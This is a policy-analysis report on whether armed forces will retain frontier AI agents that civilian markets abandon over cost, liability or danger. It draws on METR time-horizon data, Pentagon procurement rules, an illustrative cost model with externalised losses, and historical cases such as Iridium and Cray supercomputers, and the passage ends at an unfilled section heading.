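# Militaries as holders of frontier AI capabilities that civilian markets give up

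## The question, and how militaries buy AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A few companies develop these models and sell access to them, and their customers now include armed forces as well as banks and software firms. Much of the recent interest is in AI agents, which plan and take actions with software tools rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. A long-horizon agent works for hours or days on a single task with little human input.

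This report examines the claim that companies will give up long-horizon agents, and perhaps other frontier capabilities, because they are too expensive to run and too damaging when they fail, while armed forces and security agencies keep paying for them. A military may value a capability far above its market price. Much of the damage from a failure may also be an externalised cost, a loss that falls on someone other than the organisation that took the risk. If the claim is right, some of the most hazardous uses of AI would end up with the customers that are hardest for outsiders to observe. Civilian use brings complaints, lawsuits, insurers' questions and published tests, which help sustain a developer's safety culture, the shared habits by which an organisation reports, investigates and acts on hazards. Most of that pressure would disappear for a capability that only militaries used.

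### Four parts of the claim

The claim joins four statements, and any of them could turn out false while the others hold.

1. The capability exists at the frontier: some current model can do the work in practice, outside a staged demonstration.
2. Civilian withdrawal occurs: civilian buyers stop using the capability, or sellers stop offering it to them, because of price, liability or danger.
3. Military retention follows: armed forces or security agencies go on paying for the capability after civilian withdrawal.
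4. The capability does not return to civilian use within a few years.

Military purchases are evidence of retention only if civilian buyers have already withdrawn. An army that buys agents while banks also buy them is an ordinary customer, however much it spends. A price rise that drives away small customers while large ones stay does not count as withdrawal. The last statement separates a lasting division from a delay. Computing gets cheaper and models improve, so a capability that companies drop in one year may be back in their products two years later, and a military that paid for it in between would have done little more than keep it in use until then.

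All four statements also have to concern the same capability, defined by the work it does. Defining it as "the frontier" would not work because the frontier moves. A military could keep last year's best model while companies used something better. Since the whole claim requires all four statements to be true, someone who thought each was 70% likely, given the ones before it, would put the whole claim at about 24%.

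### Three routes to civilian withdrawal

Civilian markets may give up a capability because it costs more than it earns. If an agent needs $400 of computing to do what a contractor does for $300, customers leave even without an accident or a new law. The evidence for this route is prices, usage figures and customers' accounts of why they stopped. Their reasons are essential because a company that switches to a cheaper agent that does the same work has not given up the capability.

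An agent can be cheap to run and still unsaleable if its failures lead to lawsuits or insurers refuse to cover them. The evidence for this is in court judgments, settlements, insurance exclusions and contracts in which customers forbid their suppliers to use agents. Liability law makes organisations pay for losses they would otherwise push onto others, so militaries will keep agents that companies give up for this reason only if armed forces feel that pressure less than companies do.

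A developer may also decide that a model is too dangerous to sell widely. Price data don't help identify these cases, because the developer is turning away willing buyers. The relevant evidence is the developer's stated reasons, who still has access, and how long the restriction lasts. Civilians will often keep some access, as when a developer sells a model only to a few dozen vetted companies.

The routes also differ in how easily they reverse. Falling computing prices could undo a withdrawal over cost and leave one over danger untouched.

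### What a long-horizon agent does

Consumers give AI agents modest jobs, such as scheduling meetings, making purchases and booking tickets (Biddle, 2026, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*). An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a set of tools, and chooses an action such as running a command or opening a file. Surrounding software, called a scaffold, carries out the action and returns the result. The model uses the result to choose its next action, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or computing.

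A good civilian example of a long task is debugging a large, complicated piece of software. Each repair exposes another problem, which makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. This dependence of later steps on earlier ones makes a task long. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

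The nearest military equivalent is network defence, where an analyst may spend days following an intruder's traces from one machine to the next. US Army Cyber Command has been building agents for such work. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), a task force trains agents in roles such as network analyst, runs them in an isolated test environment and then lets them work inside the Army's own network. The agents still have little autonomy, because human operators check each piece of work before the agent moves on.

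An agent can run continuously without being a long-horizon agent. According to the Department of War's release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Pentagon's Agent Network uses agents to "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but does not select or strike targets on its own. By METR's distinction, this constant scanning looks more like many short tasks than one long one.

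### Time horizon and inference cost

METR's measure of what agents can handle is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form the curve is

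p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the time horizon and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Take b as 1, purely for illustration, and a horizon of eight hours. The model then has an 80% chance at a two-hour task and an 11% chance at a 64-hour one. It reaches 98% only on tasks of about ten minutes.

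That last figure matters for any task where mistakes have serious consequences. METR (2026), a note by one of the original study's main authors, warned that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that there are too few existing tests to measure reliability at 99%. The note also explains that a time horizon does not measure how long an agent can run unattended, which is the most common misreading, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people.

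The measure is also rough. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

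By May 2026 METR was warning that its tests could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, the range where long-horizon agents become interesting. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November. The update added much longer tasks, and models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. So even the first part of the claim, that the capability exists, must be assessed separately for each kind of work.

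Inference cost is the computing cost of running a trained model, separate from the cost of training it. A chatbot runs once per answer, while an agent runs at every step of a task and may reread the record of everything it has done so far each time. If it rereads the whole record and every step adds the same amount of text, the total reading over n steps grows as n(n+1)/2, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Developers reduce this by storing text the model has already processed and by summarising old steps, but long tasks still cost the most.

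Failed runs add to the cost, and METR's data suggest that for some tasks, paying for another attempt won't help. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If attempts instead succeeded or failed at random, a buyer working at the time horizon would pay for two runs per success, plus the cost of checking which run had worked.

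### Who buys AI for the Pentagon

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025) has no single AI buyer. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signs agreements with AI companies for the whole department. The office also gives military commands and headquarters staff access to commercial models through shared platforms, including an Army workspace for language models and the Maven Smart System, which runs on software from Palantir (CDAO, 2025).

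The Army, Navy and Air Force departments also buy for themselves. The statute on prototype agreements, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4022*, gives signing power to the secretaries of the military departments, the directors of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Defense Innovation Unit, and anyone else the Secretary of Defense designates. The Autonomous Warfare Command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October 2026 may become another buyer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the deadlines that followed in December.

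### Other transaction agreements

Ordinary US defence contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook on competition, pricing and accounting. An other transaction agreement is a contract exempt from most of those rules. Officials and the company negotiate its terms from scratch, which appeals to technology firms that do not want to build a special accounting system for one customer. The military can use these agreements for research, for prototypes and for producing prototypes that succeed. A prototype can be a new military application of a commercial product, so adapting an existing AI model qualifies.

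According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a prototype project above $500 million needs a written finding by the Pentagon's leadership that the work is essential to national security, and the department must notify Congress. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can award that company the production work without a new competition, so a supplier may have to compete only once, for a small pilot. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Pentagon's school for procurement staff, adds that officials must give notice of this possibility from the start.

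The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for the department's main route for buying software. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) describes them as flexible but warns of weaker accountability and less visibility into contractors' costs. It also found that the Pentagon does not systematically track which prototypes lead to production under ordinary contracts. This makes it harder to tell which capabilities the military retains, because a prototype that ends after a year and one that becomes permanent equipment can look alike in the records.

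### Ceilings, obligations and payments

A single contract can involve three sums. The ceiling is the most the government may spend under the contract. An obligation is money the government has legally committed, usually in instalments as it orders work. An outlay is money the Treasury has paid out. News reports tend to lead with the ceiling, the largest and least informative of the three.

A contract's ceiling can be far higher than what the government spends. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, and later cut the programme back. GAO's figures show $1.7 billion obligated to Microsoft under all its other transaction agreements in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, about 8% of that ceiling. The comparison is loose because it sets four years of obligations against a ten-year ceiling, but the ceiling is not a measure of spending.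 Neither are the $200 million ceilings on the Pentagon's 2025 awards to four AI companies. Even records of actual payments don't show whether anyone used the product.

### Commercial models on classified networks

Most customers reach a frontier model over the internet, on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. A classified network has no open connection to the internet, so someone has to install a copy of the model on servers cleared for secret material, and cleared staff have to maintain it. New versions need approval before installation. The developer may see little or nothing of what users ask the model to do, and the outside researchers who test public models cannot reach the classified copy.

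*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon runs commercial models on both classified and unclassified systems, with different suppliers and security levels for each. Access to a model does not guarantee access to agents. One official told Vincent that on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, "I can't build agents", and that twenty minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. But a Pentagon task force had been teaching sailors to build agents that July, so access may vary between users.

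These procurement rules apply only in the United States, and there are fewer public records of other countries' AI purchases. The four-part test applies in any country, as does the distinction between the amount a contract allows and the amount a government pays.

### Kinds of evidence

Eight kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and none covers all four parts.

- Economic reasoning can show when a military would sensibly pay for something that companies drop, though not that any military has done so.
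- Earlier technologies that lost their civilian markets can show that the pattern is possible and what ended it, but most were machines, and software is far cheaper to copy and bring back.
- Market data can reveal whether customers are leaving agents now, and seldom explain why.
- Cases of withheld models show who keeps access when a developer holds back, in numbers too small to give a rate.
- Defence budgets and solicitations record what armed forces mean to buy, which may differ from what they receive or use.
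- Contract documents give the limits that the parties agreed on paper, without showing how anyone applies them on a classified network.
- Law and audits can establish which outside checks exist and where testing has fallen short, usually a year or more after the fact.
- Accident records tell how militaries have managed other hazards, such as nuclear weapons, and can only suggest how they would manage AI.

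## The economic case for and against militaries keeping what companies drop

Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point and writes in a personal capacity, gives reasons to think that an armed force could gain by running an agent that loses money for a company. His paper, *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), describes three pressures that slow companies down but are weak, or work in reverse, inside a military.

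One difference is how much each side risks by waiting. A hospital that waits for evidence that a new tool works loses little, and its doctors avoid lawsuits. A commander who waits may face an enemy who did not. Nobody knows exactly how useful AI will be in a war, so military planners prepare for the worst case and buy early, where the same uncertainty would lead a company to hold off. The Pentagon's AI strategy treats adoption as a race, and Sullivan finds no equivalent order from above in the private sector.

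A military also avoids many of the consequences of failure. Taxpayers pay for weapons that never reach a battlefield. Sullivan interprets the Pentagon's 2025 decision to contract with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic for competing models as a willingness to absorb losses "that no business would countenance". Other losses fall on civilians in war zones. With AI tools, the Israeli military went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The law of armed conflict requires militaries to weigh civilian harm strike by strike, so even if every target was lawful, a longer list permits more total deaths, which don't appear in the military's budget.

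Secrecy hides failures in military systems. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, and a rejected applicant can sue over a biased hiring tool. Few outsiders can check a military system that way, and insiders may not know when it fails either. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, with confirmation bias a recurring problem.

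All this concerns how fast militaries adopt AI, but none of Sullivan's examples shows a military keeping a capability after companies abandoned it. Companies were buying models from the same four developers in 2025, and there was never a civilian market for choosing bombing targets.

Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. The four contracts have a combined ceiling of $800 million, and businesses risk far more than that on projects that may fail. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft spent $240 billion on research and development in 2024, according to Guarascio and Pianta (2025) in *Digital technologies*, though Amazon's figure includes infrastructure. Sullivan also presents Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed accelerator that lets foreign arms firms test products at the front, as a case of externalised risk. There, though, the firms avoid the risk and Ukraine's own soldiers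 bear much of it, presumably because their army needs the weapons.

### The civilian view that Sullivan answers

Sullivan is replying to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have very large effects, but over decades. New methods may appear quickly, but someone has to turn them into products, and then organisations have to change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the sepsis.

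Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under control largely out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars, where Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind. Firms do race to cut corners when they can push the cost of accidents onto others, as nineteenth-century steamboat and meatpacking companies did. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end once regulation makes the firms pay.

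Narayanan and Kapoor "explicitly exclude military AI" from their argument because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need deeper study. Sullivan reads this as recognition that military AI is an exception. That reading goes too far because Narayanan and Kapoor reached no finding about military AI. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

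The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both hold that people take more risks when others bear the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with nuclear technology. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, because nuclear power accidents hurt people nearby and provoked a backlash. It remains an open question how far armed forces escape the consequences of their failures.

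Their account also gives a reason to doubt that any gap between military and civilian use would last. They expect adoption to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so a lack of civilian users is poor evidence that companies have tried a capability and rejected it.

### A model of a single run

Suppose an operator has to decide whether to run an agent on some task. Running it pays if

pV − c − (1 − p)sL > 0

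where p is the chance of success, V the value of a success, c the running cost, L the total loss when the agent fails, and s the share of that loss the operator bears. All the dollar figures that follow are illustrative.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, a success is worth $10,000, each run costs $2,000 and a failure causes a loss of $8,000. A company that bears the whole loss (s = 1) expects to gain $5,000 from success, pay $2,000 to run the agent and lose $4,000 through failure, so it loses an average of $1,000 a run. A military that bears a quarter of the loss (s = 0.25) expects to lose only $1,000 through failure, so it gains an average of $2,000 a run from the same agent. It gains because other people bear the remaining $3,000 of expected loss. When their losses are counted, each military run still destroys an average of $1,000 of value.

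Rivalry affects the calculation through V, the value of a success. A military that paid for all its failures would still run the agent if a success were worth more than $12,000 to it, only a fifth more than a success is worth to the company. It would be an ordinary customer with a greater need. From outside, it would look like a military that doesn't pay for all its failures, since both keep buying, but it would have a much stronger reason to make the agent safer.

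Secrecy can leave the operator with a wrong estimate of p, the agent's chance of success. Officers who think the agent succeeds 70% of the time will expect to gain $2,600 a run, even if they bear every loss, when they actually lose $1,000. A company would probably discover the error from its accounts, but a military may not if nobody can establish afterwards whether the agent was right.

Setting s at 1 for companies, which assumes they bear the whole loss, exaggerates the contrast with militaries. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as an industry where market pressure did little to prevent harms because the harms were so hard to trace to a product. In this example, a company that did not bear just over a quarter of the loss would also keep the agent.

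The formula also assumes that the alternative to the agent is doing nothing. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, wants people to ask of any military AI system, "What was doing the job before, and how good was it?" (*Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast). If a human analyst would produce a net $3,000 on the same task, even the military that escapes most of its losses should not use the agent. If no analyst is available, the agent's $2,000 gain is enough to justify using it.

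Horowitz observed in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that Australia, Canada and many European countries often struggle to recruit soldiers, which makes technology that replaces labour attractive to them. These countries could have more reason than the Pentagon to keep an expensive AI agent, if they can get one.

### When the military pays for its own failures

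The result reverses when failure hurts the force that ran the agent, as when the agent sends ammunition to the wrong place or gives away a unit's position. If the military bears the whole loss from such a failure, that loss is $50,000, and the other figures stay the same, the military loses $22,000 a run and should drop the agent before the company does.

An operator breaks even at a success rate of (c + sL)/(V + sL). The table gives this rate for each of the three operators. Its last column converts the rate into a task length, using the time horizon curve from the previous section with b = 1 and an eight-hour horizon.

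| Operator | Loss on failure | Share borne | Result per run at p = 0.5 | Success rate needed | Longest worthwhile task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $8,000 | 100% | −$1,000 | 56% | 6.4 hours |
| Military, most of the loss falls on others | $8,000 | 25% | +$2,000 | 33% | 16 hours |
| Military in combat | $50,000 | 100% | −$22,000 | 87% | 1.2 hours |

The task lengths are only suggestive, because they assume that value, cost and loss stay fixed as tasks get longer, which would not be true of any real task. Still, the same armed force could reasonably give an agent a two-day task in one office and refuse it a two-hour task in another. Militaries are most likely to keep a capability that companies drop where its failures harm taxpayers, foreign civilians or the owners of outside computer networks. They are least likely to keep it where failures kill their own people, at least under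 governments that count their soldiers' deaths as a loss.

The gap between the company and the military that sheds most of its losses is also easy to close. The company would use the agent again if its success rate rose from 50% to 56% or its running cost fell below $1,000. Market data is needed to tell whether real agents are near either threshold.

A division would last longer if failures were much worse. If each failure causes a loss of $100,000, a military that bears a quarter of the loss would use the agent once it succeeds 77% of the time, while a company would wait until it succeeds 93% of the time. Reliability that high is also harder to demonstrate, so companies might not adopt an agent until some time after it had become good enough for them. The case for militaries keeping agents long-term is therefore strongest for agents whose rare failures do great harm to outsiders, and those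 agents also most need outside scrutiny.

### Keeping a model and sustaining a frontier

The calculations so far leave out the cost of developing the agent. Developers pay for researchers and training runs whether customers use the agent once or a billion times. These fixed costs change the answer more than anything else in the economic model.

If companies stopped buying frontier AI altogether, a military might have to pay for $10 billion a year of development alone. Spread over a million runs a year, that would add $10,000 to the cost of each run and turn the $2,000 gain per run into an $8,000 loss. To break even, the military would need five million runs a year, or each success would have to be worth $26,000 to it, 2.6 times its value to the company.

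That second condition could hold, because armed forces do sustain technologies that nobody else buys. Horowitz's standard example is stealth. But the sum is large. In the Pentagon's 2025 budget request, as Guarascio and Pianta report it, $10 billion would have been more than half of the $18 billion for science and technology and about 7% of the $143 billion for all research, development and testing. It would also have been more than twice the request for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The United States could find that money if it chose to, but few other countries could.

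So far the US government hasn't spent on military AI as though it were in a race. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget. He calls the contest with China an "adoption competition" over which side's organisations can make use of the technology. He had already argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that spending on military AI was too low to meet the usual test for an arms race. This weakens the part of Sullivan's case that rests on rivalry, because a government that believed a success was worth several times its commercial value would probably be spending more.

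For a military that already has a working copy of a model, keeping it is a much easier decision than sustaining a frontier, which requires new development spending every year. Nobody can recover the money spent on training the model, so only running costs and upkeep count. If servers, security and cleared staff cost $200 million a year, that comes to $200 a run and leaves a gain of $1,800 a run.

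Rivalry is the best reason to keep a capability that companies have dropped, but it also makes a model that nobody improves lose its usefulness faster. An agent that defended a network well last year may do badly against intruders with newer tools. In the example, the old model stops being worth its upkeep once the value of a success falls below $6,400.

An outcome between these two cases seems more likely than either. Companies might give up long-horizon agents but keep buying chatbots and short-task agents built on the same models. Developers would then keep training frontier models for those customers, and the military would pay only for the extra work of making a model reliable on long tasks. If that work cost $500 million a year, it would add $500 a run and leave a gain of $1,500. Retention is therefore affordable if companies give up only one use of frontier AI, but very expensive if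 they stop buying frontier models altogether.

### Financial intensity and organisational capital

In *The diffusion of military power*, a dissertation he later turned into a book, Horowitz used costs of this kind to build a general theory of how military innovations spread. In his theory, adoption requires money and organisational change. Financial intensity is the money required, which is higher when each unit costs more and when the technology has few commercial uses. Organisational capital is a force's capacity to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Expensive innovations favour rich states, but innovations that demand reorganisation can handicap rich states because they have the most to disrupt.

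Aircraft carriers demand a great deal of money and reorganisation. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, most countries responded to carriers by leaving the naval competition, siding with the United States, or buying submarines and anti-ship missiles to use against them. Nuclear weapons required vast sums but little reorganisation, and more states became able to acquire them as knowledge spread and the cost of entry fell.

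If Horowitz is right, few armed forces would keep a frontier capability for long. Its commercial uses hold down its financial intensity, so it would become harder to afford once companies dropped it. The United States and China might keep it, but most other countries would rely on an ally for protection or look for cheap ways to counter it.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in 2018, when the systems did narrow jobs such as recognising images. He reasoned that training needs expensive hardware, but that a finished algorithm takes far less computing power to run and spreads easily, like other software. This reasoning fits long-horizon agents less well. A single run still uses far less computing power than training, but its cost grows with every step the agent takes, so even a military with a free copy would have to pay running costs that Horowitz did not account for.

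He also described a future in which the most important military AI has no civilian counterpart, for instance software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. By 2026 he was also arguing that a chatbot trained on internet data won't help anyone detect a Russian missile launch sooner, because that takes specialised data. Such systems may well stay military, but they aren't evidence that militaries keep what companies drop, because companies never used them.

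Militaries also have their own reasons, rooted in organisational capital, to let a useful capability go. Horowitz contrasts two American projects. Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, threatened nobody's career and was easy to adopt. The Navy never funded a production version of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, and instead bought a refuelling drone to support crewed jets. Horowitz attributes the lack of funding to bureaucratic resistance. By analogy, an agent that helps analysts with their present work is more likely to survive than one that replaces a staff officer, even if the second saves more money.

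### Costly refinement, spin-off and spin-on

Mary Kaldor had the opposite worry, that armed forces keep things too long. In *The Baroque Arsenal*, from the early 1980s, she wrote that military technology is "not advanced; it is decadent", in a passage that Guarascio and Pianta quote. She argued that armed forces spend more and more on perfecting the weapons of an earlier era, even as those weapons become less suited to real military tasks. She added that this "artificially expands industries that would otherwise have contracted", which nearly defines military retention.

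In the single-run model, such refinement can turn a gain into a loss. If each upgrade raises the value of a success by 10% and doubles the running cost, the military that gains $2,000 a run would gain $500 a run after one upgrade and lose $2,950 a run after two. A buyer who followed the formula would refuse the second upgrade, but Kaldor argues that military buyers go on paying. If she is right, the formula understates how long armed forces will keep a capability. They would keep expensive, heavily customised agents even after cheaper tools could do the same work.

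This depends on suppliers that rely on military orders. The main contractors for the American missile defence programme of the 1980s were aerospace companies that also built nuclear missiles and bombers. Guarascio and Pianta found that today's large digital companies earn little from military and security contracts relative to their total revenues, though secrecy may hide some of the money. While that holds, a developer can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Civilian withdrawal from frontier AI would bring back Kaldor's conditions, because it would leave some developers with little to sell besides military work.

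Economists who study military research distinguish spin-off, in which it produces civilian technology, from spin-on, in which armed forces adapt technology developed for civilian markets. Semiconductors are the classic example of spin-off, documented by Guarascio and Pianta. The US military bought about half of all semiconductors sold in the country in the early 1960s, but its share had fallen to 10% by 1981. The economist Nathan Rosenberg, whom they quote, concluded that the major innovations did not come from projects with military research funding. Firms developed them with their own money because they could see that the military would be a large buyer. If long-horizon agents took the same course, a military that kept paying for them would retain the capability temporarily, supporting the developers until costs fell and companies returned.

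Military demand can also make a technology less suitable for civilian buyers. In the 1950s the US Air Force paid for work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine tools that followed numerical instructions. Its specifications favoured versatility and central control and took little account of cost. Much of American industry couldn't afford the result, and European and Japanese firms entered the market later with more success. An agent that developers shaped for classified networks and military planning could also become unsuitable for companies. It might never return to civilian use, while another developer sold companies a cheaper agent that did the same work. The capability would then have returned by the previous section's four-part test, even if the military model never did.

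Most technology transfer now runs from civilian to military use. Since 2001 DARPA has concentrated on dual-use digital technologies and on moving commercial technology into the armed forces, and in 2015 the Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Unit to bring it closer to commercial suppliers. Guarascio and Pianta conclude that civilian and military digital technology are converging, whereas the retention claim requires them to diverge. The Pentagon's management plan for 2022 to 2026 also expects convergence. It puts AI among the fields with "vibrant existing commercial activity", whose technology the department means to adopt, and lists hypersonic weapons and directed energy separately as defence-specific. If companies gave up frontier AI, it would move into the defence-specific group, and the Pentagon would have to pay for much more of its development.

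## Earlier technologies that civilian markets dropped

The calculations in the previous section suggest that a military can afford to keep a working copy of an AI system that companies have dropped, but may struggle to go on improving it. Earlier technologies provide a rough check on this. Armed forces kept some that civilian buyers had given up, but dropped others at about the same time as those buyers or sooner.

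### Iridium's satellite phones

Iridium, whose main backer was Motorola, put 66 satellites into low orbit so that customers could make phone calls from anywhere on Earth. It declared bankruptcy in August 1999, months after its official launch, according to a document from the Clinton Library. StrategyPage's *Support* (2002) attributes the failure to mobile networks on the ground, which had spread faster than expected and left few places without coverage. Iridium's handsets cost $3,000, according to The Register's *Sailors to use Iridium* (2000), and few people will pay that much for a phone when a cheap one works nearly everywhere they go.

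The Pentagon gave Motorola a $219 million contract for Iridium equipment and airtime in April 1999 and lost most of its investment when commercial service stopped in March 2000, according to Nextgov's *DOD out millions with Iridium* (2000). Motorola proposed to bring the satellites down unless someone made a suitable offer for Iridium.

In December 2000 a group of investors bought Iridium for $25 million, according to the Clinton Library, or $6.5 million, according to FlightGlobal. Either price was at most 0.5% of the more than $5 billion the system had cost. The Department of Defense then awarded the new company a $72 million contract for two years of unlimited airtime for 20,000 government users, or $150 per user per month. Options could take the total to $252 million by the end of 2007. The company told FlightGlobal that with this contract it needed only 40,000 more subscribers to break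 even.

Iridium was the only low-orbit system with complete global coverage, and the Pentagon's own satellites for mobile users could not carry all their traffic. Good Morning America's *Pentagon Moves to Keep Iridium Satellites Aloft* (2000) reported that officials also wanted to avoid "widespread anxiety" about satellites falling to Earth, so part of the $72 million may have paid to end a public embarrassment in an orderly way.

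SpaceDaily's *US Defense Department Renews Contract With Iridium* (2003) reported that the Pentagon renewed the contract in January 2003. Iridium had resumed commercial service in 2001, about a year after it stopped, and that service continues today. The Pentagon therefore kept the network going through a short gap in civilian use, whereas the retention claim requires a lasting division between military and civilian use. The low price was possible because bankruptcy had wiped out the cost of building the network. The new owners only had to cover running costs, much like a military that keeps an AI model someone else has already paid to train.

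### Supercomputers for codebreaking

Supercomputers are a closer match for frontier AI. From 1976 Cray Research dominated the market with vector machines, which apply the same operation to long rows of numbers very quickly. Cray built their custom processors in small numbers. By around 1990, hundreds of mass-produced microprocessors working in parallel could beat a custom machine on many tasks. By the early 2000s, clusters of ordinary processors were roughly ten times as cost-effective for work in which the processors seldom exchange data, according to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005).

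Companies gave up custom supercomputers but kept using other kinds. Industry's share of the world's 500 fastest listed machines rose from about 30% in 1993 to between 40% and 50% a decade later. Cray, which made custom machines, had about a third of the list's total computing power in 1993 and 2% in June 2004. The 2004 figure probably understates Cray's position because some classified sites keep their machines off the list.

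Codebreakers could not switch so easily. Their programs read and write at scattered points in an enormous memory, which clusters do slowly. The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on DOD Supercomputing Needs* (2000) compared how many random memory updates different machines could make per second. Cray's T90, from 1995, could make 3.2 billion, its SV1, from 1999, could make 0.7 billion, and ordinary clusters could make between 0.35 and 1 billion. Supercomputers were improving quickly by most measures but getting slower at the random memory updates codebreakers needed most. Similarly, a new AI model that is better on average might be worse at some specialised long task.

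The seller's decisions also mattered. According to Cray's *Form 10-K for the Year Ended December 31, 2002* (2003), Silicon Graphics bought Cray Research in 1996 and cancelled the successors to its two most powerful machines. In 1997 the US government put heavy duties on Japanese vector machines at Cray Research's urging. Cray argues that many customers moved to clusters because they had nothing else to buy. It had an obvious interest in that account, and the price gap explains more of the move. But the duties do show that codebreakers had a Japanese substitute, though no American one.

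In 1998 the Pentagon agreed to share the cost of developing a new vector machine, the SV2. HPCwire's *News Briefs* (1999) lists the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, among the funders. Officials expected the SV2 to make 400 billion random updates per second, 125 times as many as the T90. Cray renamed the machine the X1 and shipped the first production model in December 2002. The federal government contributed $10 million to $15 million a year to Cray's development work, according to Route Fifty's *Army is first customer for brand-new Cray X1* (2003), and military centres also bought finished machines, with the Army placing a $15 million order. US agencies provided about 79% of Cray's product revenue in 2001 and 2002.

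The Defense Science Board called the project very risky but worth its modest cost. It expected the subsidy to continue because worldwide sales of vector machines had stayed at about $500 million a year. Cray released a successor in 2007 and then stopped making vector machines, so this form of retention lasted roughly ten years. Even after adjusting for inflation, the previous section's illustrative $10 billion a year for frontier AI is several hundred times what the government paid towards Cray's development.

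The board also recommended a cheaper alternative: the Pentagon would buy commercial processors and pay only for a special memory system to connect them. The board thought such a machine could pass 1,000 billion updates a second by 2003, but doubted that anyone else would buy it, so it would still have needed a subsidy. This plan resembles the middle outcome in the previous section, where companies keep buying frontier models and the military pays only for reliability on long tasks.

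Only a small part of the government needed custom machines. The nuclear weapons laboratories and much of the Pentagon had rewritten their software for clusters, and the board found that the need for fast access to large memories was "not as widespread as it once was". Defence cuts in the 1990s had helped to shrink the market. Most of the military gave up custom machines along with everyone else, but the codebreakers kept using them, as did a few military-funded computing centres that bought the X1.

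The National Research Council found that the government's unstable funding and short-term planning had driven some companies out of the supercomputer business. It wanted the Pentagon to plan for custom supercomputers as it does for submarines, with a long-term strategy to ensure that someone can always build them.

The techniques did return to civilian use. By 2005 ordinary PC chips included vector processing, which engineers had first developed for supercomputers. The most powerful vector machine was also civilian. The Japanese government's Earth Simulator, built for climate and geophysics research, was the world's fastest computer from 2002 to 2004. A capability with too few commercial buyers can therefore end up with a public science agency, whose work is far more visible to outsiders than the NSA's.

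### Supersonic airliners and nuclear cargo ships

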